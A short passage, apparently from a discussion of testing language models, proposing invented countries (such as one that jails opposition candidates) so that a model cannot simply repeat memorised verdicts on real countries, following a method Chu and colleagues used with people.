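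Researchers could avoid this problem by using invented countries, as Chu and colleagues did when testing people. A model that had only memorised verdicts on real countries would have none to repeat for an invented state that jails the leading opposition candidates.
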